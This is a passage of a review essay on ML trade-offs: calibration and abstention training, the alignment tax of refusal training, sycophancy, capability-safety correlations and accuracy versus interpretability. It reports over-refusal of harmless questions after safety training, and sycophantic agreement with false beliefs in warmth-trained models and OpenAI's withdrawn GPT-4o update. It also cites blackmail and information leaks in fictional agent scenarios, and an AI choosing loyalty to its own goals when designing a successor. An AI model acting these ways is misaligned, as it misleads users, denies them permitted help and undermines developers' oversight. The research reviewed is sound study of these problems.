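With the ordinary reward, the model's calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time and been right 63 per cent of the time. RLCR nearly eliminated this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On the other tests, it roughly halved the calibration error to 21 points, which is still too large for anyone who wants to rely on the stated confidence. One variant first trained the model on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. In the mathematics experiments, this gave the best calibration but considerably reduced accuracy on other subjects.

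### Letting the user set the threshold

A three-valued reward fixes the threshold during training, but a doctor and a quiz player want different ones. With explicit confidence targets, which Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025, a user states the required confidence in the prompt and the model decides whether to answer. During training, the penalty varies with the stated target t. Solving the threshold formula for λ gives

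λ = t / (1 − t)

so a target of 50 per cent implies a penalty of 1, and a target of 90 per cent implies a penalty of 9.

An earlier attempt to train a model this way failed because the model behaved the same whatever the target. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026), He, He and colleagues traced the failure to a step in GRPO. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two attempts are wrong and two are abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0, which the algorithm converts to −1, −1, 1 and 1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are −9, −9, 0 and 0, but the division produces the same converted values, so the difference between the targets is lost.

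The researchers removed the division, but the penalties for very high targets were then so large that they dominated training and made it unstable. To address this, the researchers scaled down all the rewards for high targets, gradually strengthening the reduction during training. Multiplying every reward for a given target by the same positive number leaves the threshold unchanged.

For a model with four billion parameters, raising the target from 10 to 90 per cent increased abstention from about 19 to 49 per cent. The share of its answers that were correct rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the 90 per cent target.

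He and colleagues also compared their method, RLEC, with RLCR and with ordinary training on eight benchmarks. For RLCR, they kept only answers whose stated confidence met the target. The shortfall in the table is how far accuracy on the answers given fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90 per cent.

| Model size | Training | Accuracy when answering everything (per cent) | Average shortfall (points) |
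|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | Correct answers only | 58.2 | 4.9 |
| 4 billion weights | RLCR | 57.4 | 9.0 |
| 4 billion weights | RLEC | 57.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 billion weights | Correct answers only | 64.0 | 4.5 |
| 30 billion weights | RLCR | 64.2 | 2.5 |
| 30 billion weights | RLEC | 64.1 | 0.1 |

With either repair, the models could still answer almost as many questions correctly as with ordinary training. A model can reduce its shortfall by abstaining more, so the researchers also calculated a score that credits correct answers and penalises errors. RLCR scored higher for the smaller model (0.235 to 0.214) and RLEC for the larger one (0.261 to 0.236). The larger model's risk-coverage curves were similar under the two methods, but RLEC could reach lower coverage and lower risk, which is useful to someone who needs very reliable answers, even if there are few of them.

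The pooled results don't show how badly RLEC failed on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the larger RLEC model got only 8.3 per cent of questions right when it had to answer them all. Its average shortfall was 36.8 points, almost the same as with ordinary training. These figures imply that when the model could abstain, only about 9 per cent of the answers it gave were right. It abstained more than the ordinary model but could barely distinguish correct answers from made-up ones, so its risk-coverage curve was nearly flat.

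## Does alignment training make a model less accurate, or the reverse?

Besides teaching models to abstain, alignment training includes teaching them to refuse harmful requests, follow instructions and speak pleasantly. In some experiments, refusal training cut a model's accuracy on hard reasoning problems by half or more. Much of this loss seems to come from crude training methods, and better ones have nearly eliminated it in fairly small models. Training a model to be warm, or to win users' approval, can make it agree with people who are wrong while barely changing its scores on standard tests, which makes the problem harder to notice.

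### Measuring the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the task performance that a model loses when developers train it to behave as wanted. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it formally for safety training:

tax = max(0, performance before − performance after)

Performance here means the average score on harmless reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and programming. If a model's score falls from 80 to 74, the tax is 6 points. If it rises to 82, the tax is 0. The tax depends on which tasks the tester chooses, and it means little without a safety score because it doesn't measure how much safer the model became.

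*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces research on the tax to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human ratings of GPT-3's answers to train it to follow instructions, and found that it got worse on several public benchmarks. They reduced the losses by mixing in updates from pretraining, the first stage of training, so that the model kept training on ordinary text. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, but a small loss remained.

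### Refusal training that halved a model's accuracy

The largest reported losses come from reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with one of two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, the same short piece of reasoning comes before every refusal, and the refusal is flat. In SafeChain, a long chain of reasoning comes before each refusal. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

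| Model | Accuracy (per cent) | Harmful answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Learning to reason made the model much more accurate and much more willing to help with harmful requests. DirectRefusal reversed both changes and left the model less accurate than it was before it learned to reason. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

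Two other reasoning models built from the same ordinary model each lost about 15 points on the science test after DirectRefusal. After SafeChain, LIMO32B lost 8 points and became no safer, while a DeepSeek model lost 1 point and became somewhat safer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. Their safety data contained only harmful questions, with no ordinary problems to help the model maintain its reasoning, whereas Ouyang's models also trained on ordinary text. One of the three accuracy tests also has just 30 questions, so the fall from 40 to 13 per cent on it is a difference of eight questions.

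### Training a model on its own words

The DeepSeek model may have lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the text resembled its own. Xie and colleagues tested this idea on a smaller model, s1.1-7B. They had it rewrite each refusal and the reasoning behind it in its own words, then trained it on the rewrites. If a rewrite ran too long or commented on the task, they kept the original. The model's average accuracy before safety training was 57.8 per cent.

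| Refusal data | Accuracy after training on the original text (per cent) | Accuracy after training on the rewritten text (per cent) | Share of the loss recovered (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20 |

For the 32-billion-parameter version, training on a rewritten DirectRefusal recovered about 60 per cent of the lost accuracy. Safety stayed high overall, but the larger model safely answered only 82 per cent of one set of adversarial prompts, compared with 92 per cent after training on the original text.

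In a further experiment, the researchers kept the number of examples at 600 and varied how many the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29 per cent with none rewritten to 66 per cent with all rewritten. However, rewriting also replaces DirectRefusal's single fixed reasoning with varied reasoning, so some of the gain may come from variety instead of familiarity.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, train a model only on responses it wrote itself. They tell the model that a question is harmful and that it should refuse, then collect the reasoning and refusal it writes. A separate safety classifier discards unsuitable replies. The model then trains on the rest without the added instruction, along with its own ordinary answers to harmless questions. Across seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, average reasoning accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +3.5 points. In Qwen3-4B,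 harmful answers on one test fell from 38 to 10 per cent while reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5 to 77.2 per cent.

Two models of similar size also trained on each other's text. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when it learned from a DeepSeek model's replies, but only 0.5 points when it learned from its own. The DeepSeek model is the weaker reasoner, so poor examples might explain part of that loss. But the DeepSeek model also got worse when it trained on the stronger Qwen model's text, which poor examples cannot easily explain.

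Lee and colleagues' mathematics shows why a model's own text disturbs it least. Suppose a share a of the model's answers to some question passes the safety classifier. For any training text that passes,

distance from the original model = −ln(a) + distance from the model's own passing answers

Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first term is the same whatever text the developer uses, because the model has to stop giving the answers that fail. The second is zero only if the training text follows the same distribution as the model's own passing answers. On harmless questions, nearly all the model's answers pass. If 98 per cent do, discarding the rest changes average accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. This limit applies to the training text, which the model may still learn to reproduce imperfectly.

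The effect on accuracy also depends on how strongly the training alters the model. Huang and colleagues adjusted every weight, while Lee and colleagues trained only a small adapter. With an adapter, even DirectRefusal did not lower Qwen3-8B's average reasoning accuracy, although it lowered a DeepSeek model's by almost 5 points. When Xie and colleagues combined an adapter with rewritten text, s1.1-7B gave safe answers to 99 per cent of harmful prompts and lost no accuracy.

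Alignment training may also make a model refuse harmless requests, a loss that reasoning tests can miss. After training on DirectRefusal, Qwen3-8B refused 38 per cent of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 0.4 per cent. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples from DirectRefusal were enough to raise s1.1-7B's share of safe answers from 38 to 89 per cent, but the model then refused about half of the harmless questions. The model evidently could already refuse requests, but the ten examples did not teach it which ones to refuse.

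Sun and colleagues instead train on safety and reasoning problems together and correct each step. Suppose a model had only two weights, and the best change for safety was (3, −1) while the best change for reasoning was (0, 1). The −1 would undo progress in reasoning, so the method would remove it and use (3, 0) for safety. This protection is approximate and holds only for small steps and the kinds of problems used in training. The correction also weakens safety training when the two goals conflict strongly, so the researchers choose reasoning problems that conflict least with safety. They report better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion weights.

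### A cost that differs between languages

An average over English-language tests can hide which users get less helpful answers because of alignment training. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with copies whose weights had been edited to remove the tendency to refuse. They asked both versions questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Another language model then judged which reply was more helpful. The safety cost is the share of questions on which the judge preferred the edited copy. If that share were 40 per cent in English and 55 per cent in Korean, the safety cost would be 15 points higher for Korean speakers.

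Safety training generally reduced accuracy more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. In most cases, it also protected speakers of these languages less well against harmful answers. In Chinese, safety improved about as much as in English, but most of the models still lost more accuracy. Qwen3-32B lost little accuracy in some languages, but only because its safety training had little effect there.

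Refusals explain only part of this. On two of the three question sets, the two versions refused at similar rates in most languages, but the judge found the safety-trained model's answers less practical and less complete. A developer who counts only refusals would miss that loss. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because language models did both the translating and the judging, and because a model edited to stop refusing may differ from one that never had safety training.

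### Adding alignment data during pretraining

Developers usually begin alignment training after pretraining, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, began it during pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and about 1 per cent of the training text was invented documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well.

The researchers tested the models on thousands of short scenarios with two options. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time, and the model with the added documents did so 9 per cent of the time. On scenarios that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent. Filtering out text about AI helped less, lowering the 45 per cent rate to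 31 per cent. The advantage of the added documents lasted when the researchers gave both models the same conversational training and told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The rates were then 34 per cent without the documents and 9 per cent with them.

Average accuracy on seven ability tests fell from 49 to 45 per cent when the documents appeared throughout pretraining, and to 47 per cent when they appeared only near the end. With documents throughout, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66 to 55 per cent, while instruction-following did not change. Tice and colleagues call the loss minimal, but a developer competing on benchmark scores might disagree. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training with different random seeds, so chance may account for some of the difference. Choosing the better of two options is also much easier than behaving well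 through a long task, which models this small cannot attempt.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

Developers of companion and advice chatbots often train them to be friendly, which can make them less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

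| What the user wrote | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the model trained to be warm sympathises and agrees. The paper's abstract gives increases in error rate of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase for plain questions was 7.4 points.

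Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so further training alone does not explain the warm models' mistakes. Reply length does not explain them either. Warm replies were shorter, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

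The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They also did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have approved most of the warm models.

A possible cause is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and models learn the two habits together. If so, training on examples of kind but honest disagreement might separate them, though Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this. The conflict is also partly between two goals of alignment, since many users want a chatbot to be both friendly and truthful.

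### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's checks before the release had given conflicting results.

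| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI followed the users' ratings and completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

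OpenAI gave no figures for factual accuracy, so the episode is not evidence that accuracy fell. But it shows that a model can score well with users and on a company's usual tests while treating people in a way the company considers harmful. OpenAI now plans to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over such behaviour even when user trials look good. OpenAI also promised in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to let more users try new versions before release.

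### Whether capability and alignment rise together

An optimistic view is that these conflicts matter little because more capable models are also better aligned. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of 12 ability tests into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture the most variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' rankings on capability and on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

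Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences had correlations with ability of 0.79 and 0.62. Ability tests correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the preference measures are hardly distinct from ability tests. This only weakly supports the optimistic view, because people prefer competent answers, so a measure based on their preferences counts competence as alignment. Ren and colleagues warn of safetywashing, in which companies present a larger model as progress in safety.

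Later studies that measure particular behaviours have found a more mixed pattern. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with better scores on two knowledge tests completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). They were also better at telling safe from unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work (0.71 with one knowledge test and 0.49 with the other). But they were hardly better at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless (0.16 and 0.07), and in fictional scenarios they were more likely to resort to blackmail or leak information (knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding such acts). Weaker models may resort to blackmail less often because they don't work out that it would succeed.

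Lack of ability can make a model look safe. One benchmark in the study, AgentHarm, scores an agent by how much of a harmful task it completes, so a failed attempt gets the same score as a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on knowledge, had the best safety score.

Small samples can suggest trade-offs that do not exist. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures across seven models, but 0.02 across 18. This is a reason to discount *ELBench* (2026), which reports a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general ability across nine models. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.4.

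A correlation can also reflect differences between languages or developers. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model's knowledge score was higher (correlation −0.47). Removing the average differences between models and between languages almost eliminated the correlation (−0.03). Better knowledge of a language therefore does not seem to make a model safer in it.

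"Safety" may not be a single quantity that rises or falls with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) audited 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same ability rank models similarly, but tests of the same safety property often do not. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and concluded that researchers have not adequately established how capability scores relate to robust safety.

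Capability seems to help most where good behaviour depends on skill, such as understanding a request or recognising a dangerous action. Newer agents also break fewer operating rules. Capability seems to help less, and may even hurt, where good behaviour means holding back, such as resisting pressure to agree, refusing to use a harmful skill, or admitting to not knowing. Comparing models cannot isolate the effect of a particular kind of training, because developers with the resources to build more capable models may also spend more on alignment. Capability and alignment can then both improve from one generation to the next, even if the final round of safety training slightly lowers each model's accuracy.

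## Does a conflict between model properties mean a conflict between values?

Suppose nobody can interpret a hospital's most accurate tool for detecting a disease. The accuracy figures alone do not show that the hospital must choose between correct diagnoses and understanding, because people sometimes make better decisions with a less accurate model. Where a real conflict remains, evidence can often narrow the choice, but someone usually still has to judge which errors are worse.

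Fazelpour uses the term "direct correspondence" for the common conclusion that every conflict between properties of models is a conflict between the values behind them. For example, Babic and colleagues suggest that accuracy may come first in diagnosis, but that a hospital allocating scarce resources may prefer a readable but less accurate model for the sake of a fair procedure.

### London's case for accuracy in medicine

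London argued in 2019 that medicine has long accepted treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. Doctors' own judgement can be opaque too, since a doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to explain exactly how she did it.

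London concludes that when people know little about causes, they should demand tested results before explanations. If a readable tool catches 90 of every 100 cancers and an opaque one catches 95, with equally many false alarms, choosing the readable tool means missing five more cancers for every 100. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients outweigh the risk.

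London limits this argument to tasks on which developers have tested the tool. One neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could do without intensive care would endanger those patients. London therefore wants developers to test a tool on several datasets and then compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health. He wants hospitals to use it only for the decisions it was tested on, and to keep checking it. He also accepts that people can reasonably expect explanations in fields such as structural engineering, where experts understand the causes well.

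The asthma case also gives some support to readable models. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the danger, because the test patients had received the same extra care. A trial might have revealed it, but possibly only after patients were harmed. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a less accurate model in which they could see how asthma affected the predictions and correct it.

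### What a model's accuracy leaves out

Fazelpour gives three reasons why a loss of model accuracy may not mean worse decisions. One is that the model may predict the wrong thing. In one healthcare case, developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but measured need by spending on care. Spending was an especially unreliable measure for Black patients, partly because of injustice. If two patients are equally ill but one has received $10,000 of care and the other $6,000, a model that predicts spending perfectly will rank the second patient as less needy. Ranking them equally would lower the model's accuracy on spending but raise it on need. The apparent conflict between accuracy and fairness comes from the choice of measure, so the developer should correct the measure before deciding how much accuracy to give up.

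Making a model readable can also fail to achieve its purpose. A hospital might choose a simple model to win people's trust, but Lu and colleagues found that some people lost trust in a prediction when they saw it came from a simple decision tree.

A second reason is that many models advise people who make the final decision. A model adds little if it misreads the same scans as the radiologist it advises. A less accurate model that errs on different scans may help her more. A readable model may also help her notice when the model has left out something she knows. Fazelpour therefore replies to London that a less accurate but readable tool could still make doctors' diagnoses more accurate.

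Effects also change over time. Bansal and colleagues showed that updating a program to a more accurate version can make a person and the program perform worse as a team, so it may be worth giving up some accuracy to keep the program predictable. But giving up accuracy can also backfire. For example, a lender that approves more applicants from a disadvantaged group to equalise approval rates may lend to people who cannot repay. Their defaults then damage their credit scores, which can widen the gap the lender wanted to close.

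Fazelpour points out that some value conflicts remain, including some that accuracy figures do not show. For instance, managers who disagree about what makes a good applicant can cooperate by leaving the term vague, but a hiring model needs a precise definition.

### Experiments on people working with a model

The claim that less accurate models can produce more accurate decisions needs testing on people. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) supports it with calculations on real datasets, but the calculations assume that a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the task alone, and real people may behave differently.

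In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and judge the applicants' mathematical ability, for which he had objective test scores. He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect, high-performing or lower-performing AI, or none, and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with higher-quality AI judged the applicants less accurately than those with lower-quality AI, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically.

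Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how this could happen. Suppose a recruiter can always find the right answer by checking carefully, but the effort is worth it to her only if the AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If each of the AI's answers has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, she checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the chance is 5 per cent, she checks nothing and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. With a perfect AI, she is always right again. Decisions therefore get worse and then better as the AI improves. The recruiter is better off with the second AI than the first, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the errors, but a firm that wanted every decision to be right is worse off.

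Inattention cannot explain every mistake in the experiment, since a recruiter with a perfect AI could go wrong only by overriding it. The results came mainly from more experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. A firm with a perfect AI would get the most accurate decisions by removing the recruiters, so the finding matters mainly where people have to stay involved. Dell'Acqua varied the AI's quality but not its readability, so his results do not show that readability can make up for lost accuracy.

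In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) studied how well an AI's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, a property closer to readability. Their mathematical model assumes that a person follows the AI only when it is more likely to be right than she is. Suppose she is right 70 per cent of the time on her own and can choose between two AI systems.

| AI | AI's accuracy alone (per cent) | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (per cent) | Accuracy of person and AI together (per cent) |
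|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 83 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 80 |

The last column follows from Li and Steyvers' formula. The person does better with A, although B is 10 points more accurate, because she can use A's confidence to decide when to rely on her own judgement. In an experiment, 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a short animation, with help from AI systems that varied in accuracy and in how informative their confidence was. More informative confidence improved people's decisions, and a less accurate AI sometimes helped more.

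This advantage depends on what the person can contribute. If she can only guess, the more accurate AI is always better under the formula. Inkpen and Michelucci (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, found that an AI assistant helped novices, but on average they remained less accurate than the AI and would have done better to accept every recommendation. Tuning the AI to fit users' strengths and weaknesses also significantly affected their performance.

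Evidence that readability improves decisions is weaker. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz describe a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people followed a simple model's predictions more easily but made no better decisions and could not correct its mistakes. In another study, by Kaur and colleagues, people became overconfident in readable models even when the output was obviously wrong. Grote and Buchholz warn that most participants in such studies are not experts and have never used the model before. So far, the experiments support Fazelpour's claim that a less accurate model can lead to better decisions, but not the narrower claim that making a model readable will improve them.

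### Whether evidence alone can settle the choice

Grote and Buchholz argue that developers can often choose between accuracy and interpretability without appealing to moral values. By their definition, a trade-off exists only if nobody can fully satisfy both aims at once and the choice is hard because each option is better in some respect.

Developers can sometimes avoid the first condition by finding a readable model that is just as accurate, as Rudin did for predicting rearrest. They can also build expert knowledge into a neural network. One such network for breast X-rays works like the bird classifiers Rudin describes. It is nearly as accurate as the best models, and doctors can follow its reasoning.

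In other cases one aim clearly matters more, so the choice is not hard. For example, scientists use the predictions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as hypotheses to check in the laboratory, and nobody is close to fully understanding how proteins fold. Grote and Buchholz conclude that for now scientists should use the model that predicts best. They do not claim that every case has such a solution. They also leave out the large models behind chatbots because these commonly learn from the entire internet. This makes it unclear whether a right answer shows generalisation or memorised text, and under what conditions a model will stay accurate.

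The main reply comes from the argument from inductive risk, which the philosopher Richard Rudner set out in 1953. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* repeats an example from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in which a program recognises human shapes. People would accept more mistakes from the program if it switched on an office light than if it helped a self-driving car avoid pedestrians.

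The same problem arises in choosing between two models, as an invented cancer test shows.

| Model | Cancers missed | Healthy people sent for a biopsy | Total errors | Harm if a miss is 4 times as bad | Harm if a miss is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 100 | 110 | 140 | 300 |
| Y | 20 | 40 | 60 | 120 | 440 |

Suppose that, of two cancer screening models, Y is more accurate, but X misses fewer cancers and leads to more unnecessary biopsies. Y does less harm if a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, but X does less harm if it is 20 times as bad. Data on the two models cannot determine which weight is right. Choosing the more accurate model also involves a value judgement, because accuracy counts both errors as equally bad.

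In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan extends the argument from using a model to accepting what it seems to reveal about the world. She compares a network that detects skin cancer with one that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. The two use similar methods and are about equally opaque. But doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, while the link between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. People have also used false theories about faces to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan concludes that the second network needs stronger outside evidence, and that researchers need to know more about how it works. Researchers who examined it found that it relied heavily on superficial features such as makeup and hairstyle, which weakened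 its support for a theory about facial structure.

Sterkenburg takes a middle position. He argues that developers have genuine epistemic reasons (reasons to do with finding the truth) for many design choices, but that acting on those reasons inevitably involves other value judgements. This fits the cases above, where someone choosing between a readable model and an opaque one has to decide how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm only if one model misses more cancers and the other causes more unnecessary biopsies.

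### Giving up understanding knowingly or unawares

Researchers can lose something they wanted even when a choice concerns only scientific aims. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* (2026), Boge distinguishes the final aims of research, such as knowledge and understanding, from qualities that help researchers reach them, such as simplicity and predictive accuracy. He argues that giving up a final aim unknowingly matters much more than giving it up knowingly.

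AlphaFold2 is his example of a knowing sacrifice. Biologists want to know which forces fold a protein, how it folds so quickly, and how to predict its shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold2 helps only with the last of these. It was trained mainly to place atoms close to their true positions, and nothing in its training objective required it to represent how folding happens.

Boge is not very worried by this. The predictions are valuable knowledge in themselves, and researchers who want only the final shapes lose nothing. AlphaFold2 may also have learned something relevant to the mechanism. Roney and Ovchinnikov gave it single sequences and possible shapes, some of them wrong, without the evolutionary information it normally uses. Its confidence closely tracked how near each shape was to the real one, which suggests it had learned something about which shapes are physically favourable.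 Extracting that knowledge could be very difficult, but researchers know what is missing and can look for it.

His example of an unwitting sacrifice comes from particle physics. Physicists trained networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct images of familiar particle jets. They treated any new image that a network reconstructed badly as a possible sign of unknown physics. Early results were promising, but the images standing in for unknown physics were generally more complex than the familiar ones. When Finke and colleagues swapped the two groups, the network stopped detecting anomalies, because it had learned to reconstruct complex images of any kind.

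They traced the problem to the loss, which squared the error in each pixel's brightness. Leaving out a pixel of brightness 10 adds 100 to the loss, while leaving out one of brightness 1 adds only 1, so the network learned to concentrate on bright pixels. Physicists could have believed they were finding new phenomena when they were only measuring an image's complexity. Boge considers this kind of error serious because it may mislead researchers for a long time before they notice.

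His distinction is convincing for research, where the people who give up understanding are usually the ones who wanted it. It applies less well when a bank knowingly uses an opaque model, because the applicant who is refused loses the explanation but did not choose the model.

### Trusting a system without seeing inside it

If people can do without understanding a model's computation, they need some other reason to trust it. Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, argues that they are justified in believing its output if the system reliably produces scientifically sound results, and that they can judge this from evidence outside the computation. He describes three groups of indicators:

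- technical soundness, including validation against real data and the past success of similar methods
- scientific practice, including the expertise of the people involved and how well the system or its results fit established knowledge
- acceptance by other scientists after open debate

Durán shows why the first group of indicators is not enough, using the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used about 1,120 photographs of people with no convictions and 730 of people convicted of or wanted for crimes. The network scored an AUC of 0.954. When the researchers retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, roughly chance, which suggested that the original result did not come from memorising the photographs. But no accepted theory of crime supported the work, so it failed on the second group of indicators.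 Tracing the network's calculations would explain how it sorted the photographs but would not establish that faces reveal criminality.

A better case is BenevolentAI, a system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. It drew on biomedical data and research papers, and its suggestion agreed with what scientists knew about how the virus enters cells. Other researchers then debated the drug's risks. But this kind of support applies only to a particular use. IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

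One objection is that choosing the right indicators already requires some understanding of the system. Durán leaves open which indicators are relevant, how much each should count and what to do when they conflict. Assessing several of them, such as whether developers chose suitable data and settings, also requires experts who know the design. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied looked accurate until they tested it on one hospital at a time, a test that seems worth running only to someone who already suspects that a network can recognise hospitals.

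Durán could reply that this suspicion requires knowledge of hospitals and X-rays but not the ability to follow the network's computation. That is a fair answer to anyone who insists on a fully readable model. But outside tests reveal only the problems someone thinks to test for, and inspecting a model can suggest other problems, as it did when researchers found that the sexual orientation network was responding to makeup and hair.

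## How are competing criteria measured and combined into one choice?

A hospital that has tested five diagnostic models for accuracy, stability and readability can choose one in several ways. It can compare weighted sums of each model's scores. It can reject every model that falls below a minimum on some criterion and take the most accurate of the rest. Or it can identify the Pareto frontier and let someone choose from it. These procedures can select different models from the same scores, and the scores are often too uncertain to separate the leading candidates.

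### Weights, floors and frontiers

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Developers can use one during training as well as afterwards. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita, in *Towards Randomized Algorithms and Models that We Can Trust*, look for the model that minimises

λ₁ × error + λ₂ × negative flips + λ₃ × difficulty of explanation + λ₄ × unfairness + λ₅ × error under altered inputs

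A larger λ gives its criterion more weight. For certain randomised training methods, each quantity measured on enough training data is provably close to its true value. The proof doesn't help with choosing the λs.

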